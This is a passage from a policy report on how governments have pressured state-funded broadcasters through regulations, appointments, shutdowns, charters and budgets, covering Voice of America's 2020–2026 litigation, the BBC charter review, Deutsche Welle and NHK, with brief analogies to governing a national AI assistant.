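In June 2020 USAGM, VOA's parent agency, finally issued a regulation defining a breach of the firewall. Anyone in the executive branch, or anyone at a network who worked outside the newsroom, breached it by attempting to "direct, pressure, coerce, threaten, interfere with" or otherwise improperly influence the journalists' work. The regulation took effect on 11 June, a week after the Senate confirmed Michael Pack as the first chief executive under the 2016 law.

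Pack repealed the regulation, the most precise definition of the firewall, on 26 October, less than five months after it took effect. The official notice followed on 10 December. He argued that the regulation stopped him from doing what the statute required, such as checking that broadcasts met professional standards. He also thought it unconstitutional to wall off an agency that serves the president's foreign policy, and wrote that no other chief executive is separated from his own organisation by a firewall. Congress responded in December by tying the agency's 2021 funding to the statutory standards, but bills to write the regulation itself into law failed.

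### Michael Pack's seven months

VOA's director and deputy director resigned on 15 June 2020. Two days later Pack dismissed the heads of four private organisations that the agency funds. Three are broadcasters: Radio Free Asia, Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and the Middle East Broadcasting Networks. The fourth, the Open Technology Fund, pays for tools against internet censorship. Pack replaced the boards of all four, largely with political appointees from the administration, and made himself chair of each.

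Pack did not respond to GAO's requests for a meeting, so most of what GAO reports about his conduct comes from agency and network officials, some of whom had resisted him. They described few attempts to dictate a story. Most of the pressure came through decisions about staff.

When VOA's Urdu service published a video that Pack's team thought favoured one presidential candidate, VOA opened an inquiry. Political appointees took it over, and several employees lost their jobs or were suspended. The appointees also searched a White House correspondent's social media accounts for signs of bias against Trump and pressed VOA to discipline the correspondent. VOA's managers refused to order a demotion. They also resisted pressure to dismiss the director of the Persian service, whom the agency had investigated for alleged fraud and waste. The acting VOA director thought the sources were dubious and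 the outcome had been decided in advance. Pack replaced him several weeks later, and VOA then began removing the Persian service's director. New managers reinstated her in February 2021.

Pack's team also transferred VOA's standards editor, the person journalists consulted about ethics and sourcing, to an agency post where he had no duties for about four months. VOA asked for him back, or for a replacement, and got no answer. Officials told GAO that many of the lapses the agency then investigated at VOA could be traced to his absence.

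Guidance on conflicts of interest required a journalist who "liked" a Facebook post that aggressively attacked the president to stop covering the president. Network leaders believed that the investigations made some journalists censor themselves. A record of orders would not show this effect.

A political appointee once asked to join VOA's editorial meetings before the 2020 election. VOA's managers said that this would breach the firewall, and the chief executive's office dropped the request. The firewall worked because the managers recognised the breach and could refuse. They could not veto decisions about personnel or money. VOA depends on its parent agency for lawyers, recruitment and contracts, and a hiring freeze from June 2020 halted at least 75 personnel actions at VOA. The agency also let journalists' visas expire, and VOA lost at least 20 foreign staff with language and regional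 expertise as a result.

Private legal status gave the other networks some protection. Pack lifted the freeze for them after 17 days but never officially lifted it for VOA, where it lasted nine months, until his successors ended it. One of the private networks ignored the freeze, arguing that the agency had no authority to impose it. In October 2020, a local court in Washington ruled that Pack had no authority to replace the Open Technology Fund's board. The city's attorney general had argued that the move broke local nonprofit law and the fund's bylaws. By then the agency had withheld much of the fund's money, forcing 49 of its 60 projects to stop. The fund found other backers and resumed the projects, but some had lost staff in the meantime.

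### A firewall without defined limits

GAO's central finding was that Congress had never defined what the firewall permits and forbids. The statute requires the chief executive to respect independence but does not specify whether the chief executive may investigate a journalist, move an editor or attend a planning meeting. Any chief executive can therefore interpret the duty narrowly and cite the power to "direct and supervise".

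When senior agency staff sued over Pack's conduct, the Justice Department argued that the statute expressly allowed his actions and that the duty to respect independence gave courts "no meaningful standard" for judging compliance. Journalists nevertheless won some protection in *Turner v. U.S. Agency for Global Media*, a 2020 federal case that VOA staff still cite for their right to work without partisan interference.

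An inspection of internal rules can miss this weakness. The State Department's inspector general reported in December 2020 that every network had written guidance on professional standards and that internal controls generally worked well at most of them. But the inspectors had done their fieldwork between April and early June, before Pack began making changes, and the guidance they examined offered little protection against a new superior who disagreed with it.

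GAO advised Congress to define the firewall's limits in law. The advisory board approved new internal guidance in July 2024, but as of February 2026 GAO still listed the recommendation as open because Congress had not passed a definition.

Congress did act on appointments in January 2021, when it turned the advisory board into an independent agency. The board's seven members are the Secretary of State and six people whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. No more than three may belong to the same party. From then on, the head of a network could be appointed or removed only with a board majority's approval. Five members could also remove a head on their own initiative.

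These changes did not take effect until spring 2021. Before then, the Biden administration's acting chief executive used the old power, which required no one else's approval, to replace most of the network heads and board members Pack had installed. She mostly brought back the people who had served before him, and she pledged to respect the firewall.

The new rules also left the chief executive in control of VOA's resources. Senior agency officials warned GAO that a future chief executive could use that control to influence coverage without editing scripts.

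### The shutdown of March 2025

Michael Abramowitz became VOA's director in April 2024 with the board's unanimous approval. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he fired six of the board's seven members, presumably all but the Secretary of State. The board no longer had enough members to vote, so it could not approve a new director or remove the existing one.

On 14 March 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told USAGM to eliminate everything the law did not require and cut the rest to the legal minimum. The agency put Abramowitz and about 1,300 other VOA employees on indefinite leave, dismissed contractors and suspended broadcasting. Until then VOA had been working in 49 languages. *Timeline of the VOA shutdown*, by Save VOA, a campaign to restore the broadcaster, summarizes the inspector general's finding that the agency made most of these changes in a single day, a pace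 without precedent in the federal government.

Abramowitz and three colleagues sued on 26 March. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Abramowitz v. Lake*, Judge Royce Lamberth of the federal district court in Washington ruled for them on 22 April. He found that the agency had violated the 1994 Act, which requires VOA to be a reliable source of news. His injunction required the agency to bring back the staff, restore grants to two sister networks and resume VOA's programmes while the case continued.

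On 3 May an appeals panel suspended the parts of the order about staff and grants, doubting that Judge Lamberth had the power to issue them. The government had not appealed the part about programmes, so that remained in force. VOA was therefore legally required to broadcast while the order to recall its staff was on hold. In June the plaintiffs asked Lamberth to hold the agency in contempt for failing to resume programming. He declined but demanded monthly reports.

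Kari Lake, a former Senate candidate whom Trump had sent to the agency as an adviser, then tried to remove the director, Abramowitz. In July the agency told him to accept a post in Greenville, North Carolina, or lose his job. WBHM's *Federal judge says Kari Lake can’t fire Voice of America director* describes the post as supervising a handful of employees at a shortwave transmission site. Abramowitz did not accept, and on 1 August the agency notified him that it had decided to remove him. Judge Lamberth blocked the removal on 28 August because the board had not approved it. A day later the agency announced mass layoffs. Lamberth paused them at the end of September, noting that the government had repeatedly refused to comply with his orders.

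Lake meanwhile served as acting chief executive from 31 July until November 2025, without Senate confirmation. In March 2026 Lamberth, of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, held in *Widakuswara v. Lake* (2026) that the Constitution and the law on temporary appointments had barred her from the role. The ruling voided everything she had done in it, including the August layoffs, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge voids Voice of America layoffs*.

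The broadest ruling came on 17 March 2026, a year after the shutdown. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, Lamberth held that the effort to shut down VOA was unlawful and ordered the government to restore operations and send more than 1,000 employees back to work.

Six months later VOA was still a fraction of its former size. Save VOA reports that at a hearing on 15 September, Lamberth asked the government's lawyers, "Why have you refused to tell me what happened to the agency?" He then ordered USAGM to document its authority for running VOA at such a reduced level and to account for its spending from the $653 million Congress had appropriated for the agency that year.

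VOA's main English website resumed on 5 October after almost 19 months, carrying stories translated from other language services. VOA was broadcasting in eight languages, none of them English. On 13 October the government argued that parts of the litigation were moot because the agency had changed its policies and operations since the shutdown began. It submitted a programme plan and a list of positions to fill, 17 of them at VOA. Save VOA says the plan contains no reasons for the smaller number of languages. Sarah Rogers, Trump's nominee for chief executive, had told senators in July that she was open to restoring more languages, but offered few specifics.

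### The dispute over content

The disputes over staff and airtime were about whether VOA would survive. In March 2026, while the courts were blocking the closure, journalists sued over what the remaining services were broadcasting. Their complaint in *Newhouse v. U.S. Agency for Global Media* (2026) contains the accusations described earlier, of suppressed stories and White House talking points.

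Most of the complaint's details concern Iran. It accuses managers of suppressing interviews, footage and reports about anti-government protests there, and of banning the Persian service from covering some opposition groups. The alleged bans came while the United States was at war with Iran, when the service's audience especially needed independent news. The plaintiffs say the Mandarin service presented the talking points as news.

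No court has yet tested these allegations. The lead plaintiff, Barry Newhouse, ran VOA's central newsroom until December 2025, but he and two of the other journalists were on leave when they sued. The fourth, Ksenia Turkova, had turned down an offer to return in September 2025 because she expected censorship. The plaintiffs may therefore have to rely on colleagues inside VOA for evidence about recent decisions.

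On 31 July, the plaintiffs opposed the government's motion to dismiss, arguing that the restrictions discriminate by viewpoint and so violate the free speech rights of VOA's journalists and listeners. They also rely on the duty to respect professional independence, a provision the Justice Department had called too vague to enforce. A ruling on that duty would define the firewall more clearly than any of the decisions about the shutdown, because the alleged interference concerns individual stories.

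### The government's case

The administration's main argument is that VOA should be under democratic control, because it is part of the executive branch and spends public money, and voters elect a president to run that branch and foreign policy. Lake told a House committee in June 2025 that VOA's content should be "in alignment with our foreign policy" and that the firewall had to be removed. She later complained that VOA could "go completely rogue" and that the president could not phone and stop it. Pack had made much the same argument five years earlier, in more legal language.

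The argument has a basis in the statute. Congress told the chief executive to assess broadcasts within the "broad foreign policy objectives" of the United States and to ensure that they met professional standards. If VOA's reporting were persistently slanted, someone outside the newsroom would need the power to act. Yet the same law makes objective news the purpose of the service, and the VOA Charter treats the trust of foreign listeners as a national interest. If a president could stop an unwelcome report by phone, the president would have more control over the message, but listeners abroad would have less reason to believe it.

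The White House also accused VOA of political bias. The day after the executive order, it published a list of complaints, including that VOA had played down the story of Hunter Biden's laptop, treated Joe Biden too favourably as a candidate and run a segment on transgender migrants. Lake said that VOA often repeated the talking points of America's adversaries. A few examples from a broadcaster that works in 49 languages cannot show whether its coverage was slanted overall.

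The agency already had a way to investigate such complaints without giving officials control of stories. Under its procedures, the network handled individual lapses, and the agency reviewed a random sample of a service's output if lapses were widespread over a long period. It had commissioned a similar review in 2019, when independent experts examined a large sample of Office of Cuba Broadcasting programmes after complaints about the office's journalism. The March 2025 shutdown, by contrast, stopped programmes regardless of their quality.

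The complaints about waste have firmer support. Lake attacked a costly 15-year office lease, and independent auditors had reported the same weakness in the agency's supervision of grants every year from 2016 to 2020. Each year, the agency failed to carry out at least 40 per cent of the checks the auditors tested. About a third of the agency's money went to the grantees concerned.

But the inspector general's report of September 2026 weakens the claim that the agency was cutting waste. According to Save VOA's summary, the agency could not show that it had sufficiently weighed the likely costs and benefits of its cuts, or that it had used data to decide on them, even when it had the data. It therefore could not produce the comparison of services that cutting waste would have required. The inspector general also concluded that USAGM had failed to consider many basic laws and had damaged its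 ability to do the work that Congress required.

### The appeals court ruling of November 2026

The federal appeals court in Washington heard the argument about presidential control in the dispute over Abramowitz's job. On 10 November 2026, three judges unanimously upheld Lamberth's order. Judge Pillard (2026) wrote in *Abramowitz v. Lake* that the agency's leaders had "ignored that statute" when they tried to remove the director without the board.

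The government first contested the court's power to hear the case. Federal employees normally must take complaints about dismissal to a specialised board. The judges held that this route did not apply, because the rule on removing VOA's director does more than protect an employee. Reason's *Does the President's Removal Power Extend to the Voice of America?* (2026) quotes Pillard calling the rule a "durable barrier" against any breach of the firewall. The judges also confirmed that a court could order the agency not to carry out an illegal dismissal.

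The harder question was whether Congress may shield the director from the president at all. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court had affirmed the president's presumptive power to remove principal officers, the top officials who answer directly to the president. VOA's director is an inferior officer, who serves under a department head. Pillard reasoned that the president controls the director indirectly, because the president controls the board and the board controls the director. In Pillard's view, it did not matter that USAGM, rather than the board, supervises VOA's daily work.

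This reasoning protects the director but relies on the president's power to remove the board's members. With six seats empty, the board cannot vote, so nobody can lawfully remove Abramowitz, an odd result that Reason criticises. The president's control over the board has no practical effect while the board cannot act. However, the president created the vacancies and can nominate people to fill them, subject to Senate approval.

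A full board might not protect the director for long either. If the limit of three members from one party applies only to the six appointed members, a president could fill three seats with allies. With the Secretary of State, they would form a majority of four and could approve a removal. Even then, the 2021 law would require the president to win Senate votes and act in the open, which is more than Pack had to do.

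The decision may not be final. Reason expects the administration to seek further review and ultimately go to the Supreme Court, which could use the case to reconsider how far Congress may protect inferior officers. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press welcomed the decision for recognising that the protections are important and legal (Reporters Committee, *Trump administration illegally fired Voice of America director, federal appeals court rules*, 2026).

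### What the courts enforced, and how late

| Protection | How officials tested it | Outcome by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Board approval for removing the director | Removal letter to Abramowitz, 1 August 2025 | Judge blocked the removal after four weeks; appeals court agreed after 15 months |
| Duty to provide reliable news | Suspension of broadcasting, March 2025 | First order after about five weeks; ruling against the shutdown after a year; eight of 49 languages on air in October 2026 |
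| Limits on who may run the agency | Lake's service as acting chief executive from July 2025 | Judge voided her actions over three months after she gave up the post |
| Duty to respect professional independence | Alleged control of stories, 2025–26 | Lawsuit filed in March 2026; no ruling on the claims |
| Firewall regulation | Pack's repeal, October 2020 | Congress tied one year's funding to the statutory standards; regulation gone |
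| Bipartisan board | Dismissal of six members, January 2025 | Seats still empty |

Courts acted fastest on the most specific rule. The 2021 law in effect bars anyone from removing the director without a majority vote of the board, and the board had not voted, so Lamberth did not have to judge whether the agency had respected anyone's integrity. The duty to respect independence was 27 years older and covered far more of what can go wrong in a newsroom, but because it was vague, the government had an argument against every claim that relied on it.

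Even a quick ruling could protect only part of what the firewall was for. Abramowitz kept the title of director, while most of the services he had directed stayed off the air. The agency could silence a language service without ordering a change to any story, by putting the staff on leave, letting contracts end and arguing for months about which court had jurisdiction. Listeners who found another source in that time may not come back when a judge rules that the closure was illegal.

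The statute gave the government room to do this because it sets detailed standards for what VOA broadcasts but leaves open to dispute how large the service must be. The executive order relied on that gap when it required the agency to shrink to the legal minimum. The parties were still disputing that minimum in September 2026, when Lamberth demanded the legal basis for the reduced service. Congress had kept appropriating money, but that alone did not put programmes back on the air.

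A government could bypass a similar rule for an AI assistant by withdrawing the assistant, or only its versions in certain languages, without changing any of its answers. To prevent that, the law would have to specify a minimum service, name someone with the right to sue, and give that person quick access to a court. VOA's staff had to sue to establish most of this after they had been taken off the air.

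## Charters, appointments and funding: the BBC World Service and Deutsche Welle

The shutdown of Voice of America was so abrupt that its director was in court within two weeks. A government that wants a friendlier broadcaster usually has slower methods, which are harder to challenge. It can let the broadcaster's founding document near expiry, choose its leaders, or set its funding. The BBC and Deutsche Welle both have strong guarantees of editorial independence, but their governments keep some of these powers.

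### A charter with an end date

The BBC exists under a Royal Charter, which the monarch grants on ministers' advice. Under article 3, the BBC "must be independent in all matters concerning the fulfilment of its Mission", particularly in editorial and creative decisions. But this independence is subject to the rest of the Charter, the general law and the Framework Agreement, a more detailed document that the BBC and the government negotiate.

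One of those exceptions, a large one, is that the Framework Agreement lets ministers direct the BBC in writing not to broadcast specified material, although the BBC may tell its audience about the direction. Margaret Thatcher's government used an earlier version of this power in October 1988 to keep the voices of people speaking for Sinn Féin and several other Northern Irish groups off the air. The ban lasted until 1994. Broadcasters hired actors to read the words, and viewers at least knew why. Users of an AI assistant would need a similar disclosure rule for its system prompt.

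Charters normally last about ten years, but the BBC's current one, which took effect in January 2017, lasts eleven. *Britain's Story* (2025), the UK government green paper that opened the present review, acknowledges that the BBC would cease to exist at midnight on 31 December 2027 if no new charter replaced it. During the previous review, a parliamentary committee proposed a term of eleven or twelve years. Digital TV Europe's *BBC Trust should be abolished says government committee* reports that the BBC agreed, arguing that its independence required taking it out of the political cycle.

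A charter's end date gives ministers influence even if they never threaten anyone. For two or three years beforehand, BBC executives need the government's agreement on the corporation's duties, management and income, while BBC journalists are reporting on that government. Tim Davie, the BBC's director general until 2026, objected especially that the BBC could disappear because a government did nothing. IBC quotes his proposal for a charter that continues until Parliament, or some other body, decides to end it. A company that supplies an AI assistant on a three-year government contract would face the same pressure almost all the time.

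### Who chooses the board

The BBC's board has ten non-executive members and four executives. The government runs the appointment of five of the ten: the chair and one member each for England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The board appoints the others. It also sets the BBC's strategy and budget and chooses the director general, who is the BBC's editor-in-chief.

Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, told MPs in July 2026 that she had no role in choosing Matt Brittin as the BBC's director general, and described this as a protection against political interference (Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). The protection is partial, because the government picks the chair, who leads the selection.

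Richard Sharp's case shows how an appointment can damage a broadcaster without any interference in its programmes. Boris Johnson's government made Sharp chair of the BBC in 2021. He resigned in April 2023, after the barrister Adam Heppinstall found that he had not told the selection panel about his contact with Johnson over a man who was offering to help with the prime minister's finances. *Written evidence submitted by Professor Catherine Johnson*, a submission to MPs, cites a recent BBC survey in which fewer than half of respondents believed the BBC was independent. The survey does not show how much of that doubt comes from appointments.

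### What ministers decide at the World Service

Ministers have more say over the World Service than over the BBC's domestic channels. The BBC needs the Foreign Secretary's agreement to open or close a language service, which in effect gives the minister a veto. But the Foreign Secretary may not decide what a service reports, whom it interviews or how it describes British policy.

The veto can protect a service as well as threaten one. When the BBC had to cut spending deeply in 2011, the Foreign Secretary, William Hague, approved the closure of five services, including Albanian and Serbian. He told the Commons that the BBC had first suggested closing up to 13 and that he had refused. Four years later the government offered new money and named the places it wanted to reach, including North Korea, Russia and parts of Africa. The BBC then announced 11 new language services, including one in Korean.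 Its editors controlled the Korean bulletins, but the government's foreign policy had a good deal to do with the creation of the service.

The Foreign Office paid for the whole World Service until 2014, when the cost moved to the licence fee that British households pay to watch television. In 2016 the Foreign Office began contributing again through a grant. According to a minister's answer in UK Parliament's *BBC World Service* (2026), the grant is now £148 million, up from £104 million in 2024, and the service reaches 355 million people a week. Inquisitr's *Lisa Nandy says UK considering household levy* (2026) reports that the licence fee covers two-thirds of the budget.

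With this split, an angry Foreign Secretary could remove about a third of the World Service's money, but that would not be enough to close it. But the service now competes for licence fee money with programmes that British households watch, and when that income falls, BBC managers have a reason to cut the foreign services first.

### The Suez crisis

In 1956 the World Service, then called the External Services, had no financial protection from the government, because the Foreign Office supplied all its money. On 26 July Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal. British prime minister Anthony Eden prepared to take the canal back by force, and Britain was soon bitterly divided. The External Services reported the division in Arabic as well as in English, and their press reviews quoted newspapers that opposed Eden. Ministers thought this encouraged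 Nasser. The BBC believed that foreign listeners would stop trusting a station that hid an argument they could hear about elsewhere.

Eden first pressed the BBC through its chairman, Sir Alexander Cadogan, a former head of the Foreign Office who also sat on the Suez Canal Company's board. In August, BBC managers were reluctant to give television time to Robert Menzies, the Australian prime minister, who supported Eden. Eden complained to Cadogan, and the BBC gave Menzies the broadcast.

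In late October, days before the invasion of Egypt, ministers told the BBC that they intended to cut about £1 million from the External Services' grant. They also sent a Foreign Office liaison officer to the services' studios at Bush House. The officer could advise and complain, but the editors kept control of the bulletins. On 4 November, with British troops about to land, the BBC let the Labour leader, Hugh Gaitskell, answer a broadcast by the prime minister, Anthony Eden. Gaitskell called on Conservative MPs to remove Eden.

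The best-known threat is also the least certain. Harman Grisewood, a senior BBC official, wrote in his memoirs that Eden had told the Lord Chancellor to draft an instrument for taking over the whole BBC. Grisewood had heard this from William Clark, Eden's press secretary, who resigned over Suez. The story rests on the two men's memories, and no draft appears in the published histories. The historian Tony Shaw, who re-examined the episode in the 1990s, considers the story of a defiant BBC partly a myth. He finds that the BBC was more accommodating in the months before the invasion than it later recalled. The evidence for the threatened budget cut and the liaison officer is much firmer.

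On 30 October the government did requisition a different station, Sharq al-Adna, a popular Arabic broadcaster in Cyprus that Britain secretly controlled. It had built its audience with music and fairly credible news, but the government renamed it the Voice of Britain and filled it with war propaganda. Many of the Arab staff walked out, the broadcasts persuaded few people, and the station closed the following year.

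The BBC resisted government pressure over Suez, but it did not have to do so for long. The fighting stopped within about a week, and Eden left office in January 1957, before the government could hold the BBC to a full year on a reduced grant. Ministers had failed to control what the bulletins said, but they could still decide which languages the BBC broadcast in, and a review later in 1957 ended several services to Western Europe and expanded the Arabic one.

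### The review of 2025–26

The December 2025 green paper promised to protect the BBC's editorial independence under the next charter. It accepted that the charter's fixed end date creates uncertainty and, as some commentators argue, an opening for political interference, but insisted on regular reviews. It also noted that the Bank of England has a permanent charter, although detailed legislation accompanies it.

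Nandy later pledged to make the BBC's charter permanent too. In July the Conservative MP Damian Hinds asked her what would be permanent about it. She answered that the BBC's existence would no longer be in question, but that its remit, structures and funding would still be negotiated every decade. Hinds observed that without funding there would be no BBC. Nandy conceded that a future government could cause "enormous vandalism", which she called "the nature of democracy".

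So the pledge would address Davie's complaint by preventing the BBC from ending by default. But the BBC and the government would still bargain every ten years, and a government could still ask for concessions in return for a good settlement.

Nandy wants to end the government's power to appoint the BBC board's four national members and to add staff representatives to the board. She would keep the power to appoint the chair, because she thinks someone must answer to Parliament through the government.

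Two parliamentary committees have since reported. In September, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee wrote to Nandy that the government must either fund any new duties or accept that the BBC will do less elsewhere (*Time for a “bold, confident and unapologetic” approach*, 2026). This matters for independence because a government can strain a service without changing its budget if it gives the broadcaster enough other work.

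On 1 October the Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, which had questioned Nandy, called for an end to political appointments to the board. Its *BBC Royal Charter Review* (2026) recommends more independence "in fact and in perception" and a universal source of funding. The MPs also want a permanent charter with formal public engagement every ten years. Cooper-Fiske (2026) reports in *MPs recommend BBC charter renewal scrapped and licence fee extended beyond TV* that they want the licence fee to cover more than television.

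Campaigners have proposed bodies that could take over the ministers' powers. VLV, an association of listeners and viewers, wants a non-partisan commission to propose the level of the licence fee after public consultation, and would hand board appointments to an independent body (*Culture Media and Sport Committee BBC Royal Charter Review inquiry response*, 2026). The think tank Demos also wants an appointments commission, and its *Cross-party MPs back a stronger, more independent BBC* (2026) proposes a "public lock", under which any charter change that threatened the BBC's future would need supermajorities in all four of the UK's legislatures and deliberation by a citizens' assembly.

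An appointments commission would still leave someone to appoint the commissioners, but it would help if their terms were staggered across several governments. The public lock requires approval from the Northern Ireland Assembly, which cannot give it while suspended and was not functioning for about five of the seven years to February 2024. A suspension would protect the BBC from a hostile government but could also block a rescue, much as the empty seats on the American broadcasting board have prevented any vote.

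The government had still not published its white paper on 8 December 2026, when Nandy promised to publish it before Christmas. She also said a levy on every household was under consideration, though she had told MPs in July that it would be too hard on families. A week earlier the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had told MPs he had made no decision. By then more than 600,000 people had signed a petition against making streaming customers pay the licence fee (Hibbs, 2026, *PM says TV licence fee must be "fair to everyone"*).

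Nandy has consistently ruled out paying for the BBC from general taxation because, she said, ministers could then threaten to hold back its money, which would have a "chilling effect" on the BBC. The same objection applies to the Foreign Office grant, which her government has raised by 42 per cent, increasing the amount the Foreign Office could withhold. A Foreign Office minister said in another parliamentary answer that the grant's future is part of the charter review.

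### Deutsche Welle's law and budget

The Deutsche Welle Act, a federal law of 1997 that parliament substantially revised in 2004, set up Deutsche Welle as a self-governing public institution with no end date and no charter to renew. Under the Act, its job is to present Germany as a European cultural nation and a free, democratic state under the rule of law, and to provide a forum for German and other views on important subjects. That purpose is closer to diplomacy than the BBC's, so the rules on interference matter more.

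German law distinguishes two kinds of state supervision. Under *Rechtsaufsicht* (legal supervision), a ministry checks whether an institution is obeying the law. Under *Fachaufsicht*, it may also judge how well or wisely the institution does its work. The Act allows the federal government only legal supervision of Deutsche Welle, so an official has no authority to object that an interview was unhelpful to German foreign policy.

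Deutsche Welle's Broadcasting Council oversees the programmes and elects the director general for six years. Under the Act it has 17 members. Each house of parliament chooses two, the federal government names three, and organisations such as churches, trade unions and employers' associations choose the other ten. The council elected the present director general, Barbara Massing, who took office in October 2025. A German chancellor therefore cannot install a head of Deutsche Welle the way an American president can nominate a chief executive of VOA's parent agency.

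Seven of the 17 members of Deutsche Welle's council, or 41 per cent, still come from the state. In 2014 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that politicians and others close to the state could fill no more than a third of the seats on the supervisory bodies of ZDF, a national television channel. Deutsche Welle's council exceeds that limit, though lawyers can argue over how far the ruling binds a broadcaster that addresses foreigners.

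Funding is the weaker part of the arrangement. Deutsche Welle drafts a four-year plan of its tasks, the government and parliament comment on it, and the broadcaster makes the final decision. This gives politicians a public way to discuss priorities and, unlike the British arrangement, leaves the choice of languages to the broadcaster. But parliament sets the federal grant each year and does not have to fund everything in the plan. Nothing suggests that the cut for 2026 was punishment for any report, but a punitive cut could look exactly the same, because a finance minister can always cite the deficit.

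### A government order that named a subject

Japanese law let ministers decide more than languages and objectives. NHK's international service made broadcasts that the government ordered. For decades the orders mentioned only general categories, such as important national policies, but in November 2006 the communications minister, Yoshihide Suga, told NHK to pay particular attention in its shortwave radio service to North Korea's abductions of Japanese citizens.

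The abductions were real, and NHK was already covering them. Japanese newspapers and lawyers objected to the precedent, because a minister who could order coverage of this subject could later choose another for political convenience. NHK said it would keep its editorial freedom, and the order did not specify what any report should conclude. Parliament changed the law in 2007 so that the minister now makes a request, which NHK must try to meet, but the minister can still specify content. Covering a subject more often also makes it seem more important to listeners, even when every report is accurate.

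### How quickly a displeased government can act

A government can change any arrangement for funding a broadcaster, but arrangements differ in how long a minister who dislikes a story must wait to do so and how publicly the minister must act.

| Funding model | Example | Earliest way to apply pressure | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | Deutsche Welle; in the past, the whole World Service | The next budget, or sooner if officials can withhold money | A vote in parliament |
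| Multi-year settlement | The BBC licence fee, 2022 to 2028 | The next settlement, although ministers can trim the terms earlier | The published agreement |
| Levy with an independent commission | Germany's domestic broadcasters | Several years, with a risk of losing in court | Constitutional law |
| Endowment | Proposal for British public-service news | A new law to seize or redirect the fund | Trustees and property law |
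| Own revenue | The BBC's commercial arm | New restrictions on what the broadcaster may sell | Customers and competition law |

A government can put pressure on a broadcaster faster through its annual budget than through its charter or appointments. In America, Voice of America went off the air even though Congress had voted to fund it. A funding cut would affect an AI assistant even sooner, because it needs computing power every hour and cannot fall back on old programmes.

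A multi-year funding settlement constrains ministers less than its name suggests. In 2022 the government agreed to freeze the licence fee for two years and then raise it with inflation. In December 2023, before the first rise, it chose a lower measure of inflation than the BBC had expected. The fee rose to £169.50 the following April, about £4 less than under the earlier formula. Ministers said they were protecting households from a steep rise, which was quite possibly true, and the decision was popular.

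Ministers can also weaken a levy like Britain's without cutting it, by loading costs onto it. In October 2010, after only days of negotiation, the government froze the licence fee and moved the World Service onto it. In 2015 it passed the cost of free television licences for people over 75 to the BBC. According to the green paper, the BBC's real licence fee income has fallen by more than 30 per cent in a decade, partly because some households have stopped paying.

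Germany's domestic broadcasters have the best protection in practice. A household fee funds them, and an independent commission of experts (KEF) calculates how much they need. All sixteen states must approve any change to the fee. In December 2020 Saxony-Anhalt refused to approve an increase of 86 cents a month. The following summer the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that a state could not block the commission's recommendation without a good reason, and put the increase into effect itself. The states still held up the next increase, due in January 2025, so even this system depends on governments accepting the result or a court acting promptly. Deutsche Welle is a federal broadcaster and gets no money from the fee.

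An endowment would remove the yearly funding decision. Deegan, in *Public Media 2028*, proposes a permanent fund of £20 billion for independent public-service news in Britain. If the fund could safely spend 4 per cent a year, it would provide £800 million annually. At the same rate, replacing only the Foreign Office's £148 million would take an endowment of £3.7 billion. Few finance ministers would give that much to an institution they could not then influence, and the fund's income would depend on the markets. Still, a national AI assistant is a smaller undertaking than the BBC, and its founders might persuade a government to pay several years' costs into a trust at the start, when ministers are keenest on the project.

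Earning its own money seems to give a broadcaster the most freedom, though commercial income suits some work better than others. The BBC's commercial arm has returned about £860 million to its public services since 2016, but Nandy argues that advertising would push the BBC to chase ratings. The World Service has a more basic problem, because many of the people who most need independent news cannot pay for it and advertisers have little interest in them.

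On the evidence of these cases, mixed funding helps if different people control each source. The World Service has two sources of income, but one cabinet ultimately decides on both. If a ministry provided a grant and a commission set a levy, a government would be much less able to cut all the funding at once.

### The case against more insulation

Nandy makes the democratic argument against going much further. People who watch live television in Britain must pay the licence fee whether or not they use the BBC, so she thinks elected politicians should set it. An independent commission might recommend a rise that the BBC needs but many families cannot afford, and voters could not vote anyone out over it. She also notes that Parliament summons her when the BBC has a crisis, and few MPs are asking for less scrutiny after its recent editorial failures.

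This is a good argument for keeping the final decision on the fee with Parliament, but a weaker one for leaving the whole process to ministers. VLV's plan would also keep politicians accountable. The government would still receive a proposal and could presumably reject it, but the figure and the evidence for it would be public, so the government would have to explain a punitive cut.

Holding the BBC to account does not require the power to appoint its leaders. Committees of MPs question the chair and director general, the National Audit Office examines the accounts, and Ofcom regulates the programmes. All of them can criticise the BBC severely after the event, though none can choose its editors. Nandy herself regards the director general as accountable, even though she has no part in that appointment. She has not explained why a chair chosen by someone else would be harder to question.

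The argument is persuasive against a broadcaster that chooses its own board, sets its own income and judges its own mistakes, because it could decline for years with nobody able to correct it. Nandy considered turning the BBC into a mutual, owned by its members, but was wary of the idea and called the National Trust, a heritage charity with millions of members, a cautionary tale. The more a government gives up its influence over money and appointments, the more an independent broadcaster needs outsiders who can examine its work and make it correct its mistakes.

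## Errors, complaints and outside regulators

A British viewer who thinks the BBC has misreported a political story can complain first to the BBC. The complaint may then go to Ofcom, the regulator, and in rare cases it ends in a fine. Ofcom also decides which foreign state channels may broadcast in Britain.

### From complaint to sanction

Suppose a BBC bulletin covers the audit of the flood-relief contracts but leaves out the minister's denial. A viewer can check it against the BBC's published Editorial Guidelines, which include the requirements of Ofcom's Broadcasting Code and go further in some areas.

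In its complaints framework, the BBC (2020) asks viewers to identify the programme, the date and the fault, normally within 30 working days of the broadcast. BBC staff aim to send a first reply within ten working days, and did so for 93 per cent of complaints in the first half of June (BBC, 2026). In that fortnight 103 people complained that *Newsnight* had misquoted the politician Nigel Farage.

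A viewer who rejects the BBC's first reply to a complaint can ask for a second, from a manager or a member of the editorial team, and can then appeal to the Executive Complaints Unit. The unit is part of the BBC but is supposed to judge independently of the programme's makers. If the BBC accepts that it was wrong, it can publish a correction, apologise or change its practice. Few complaints reach the unit. The BBC can receive more than 250,000 complaints a year, but the unit made 14 findings between 3 and 16 November 2025, according to the BBC (2025).

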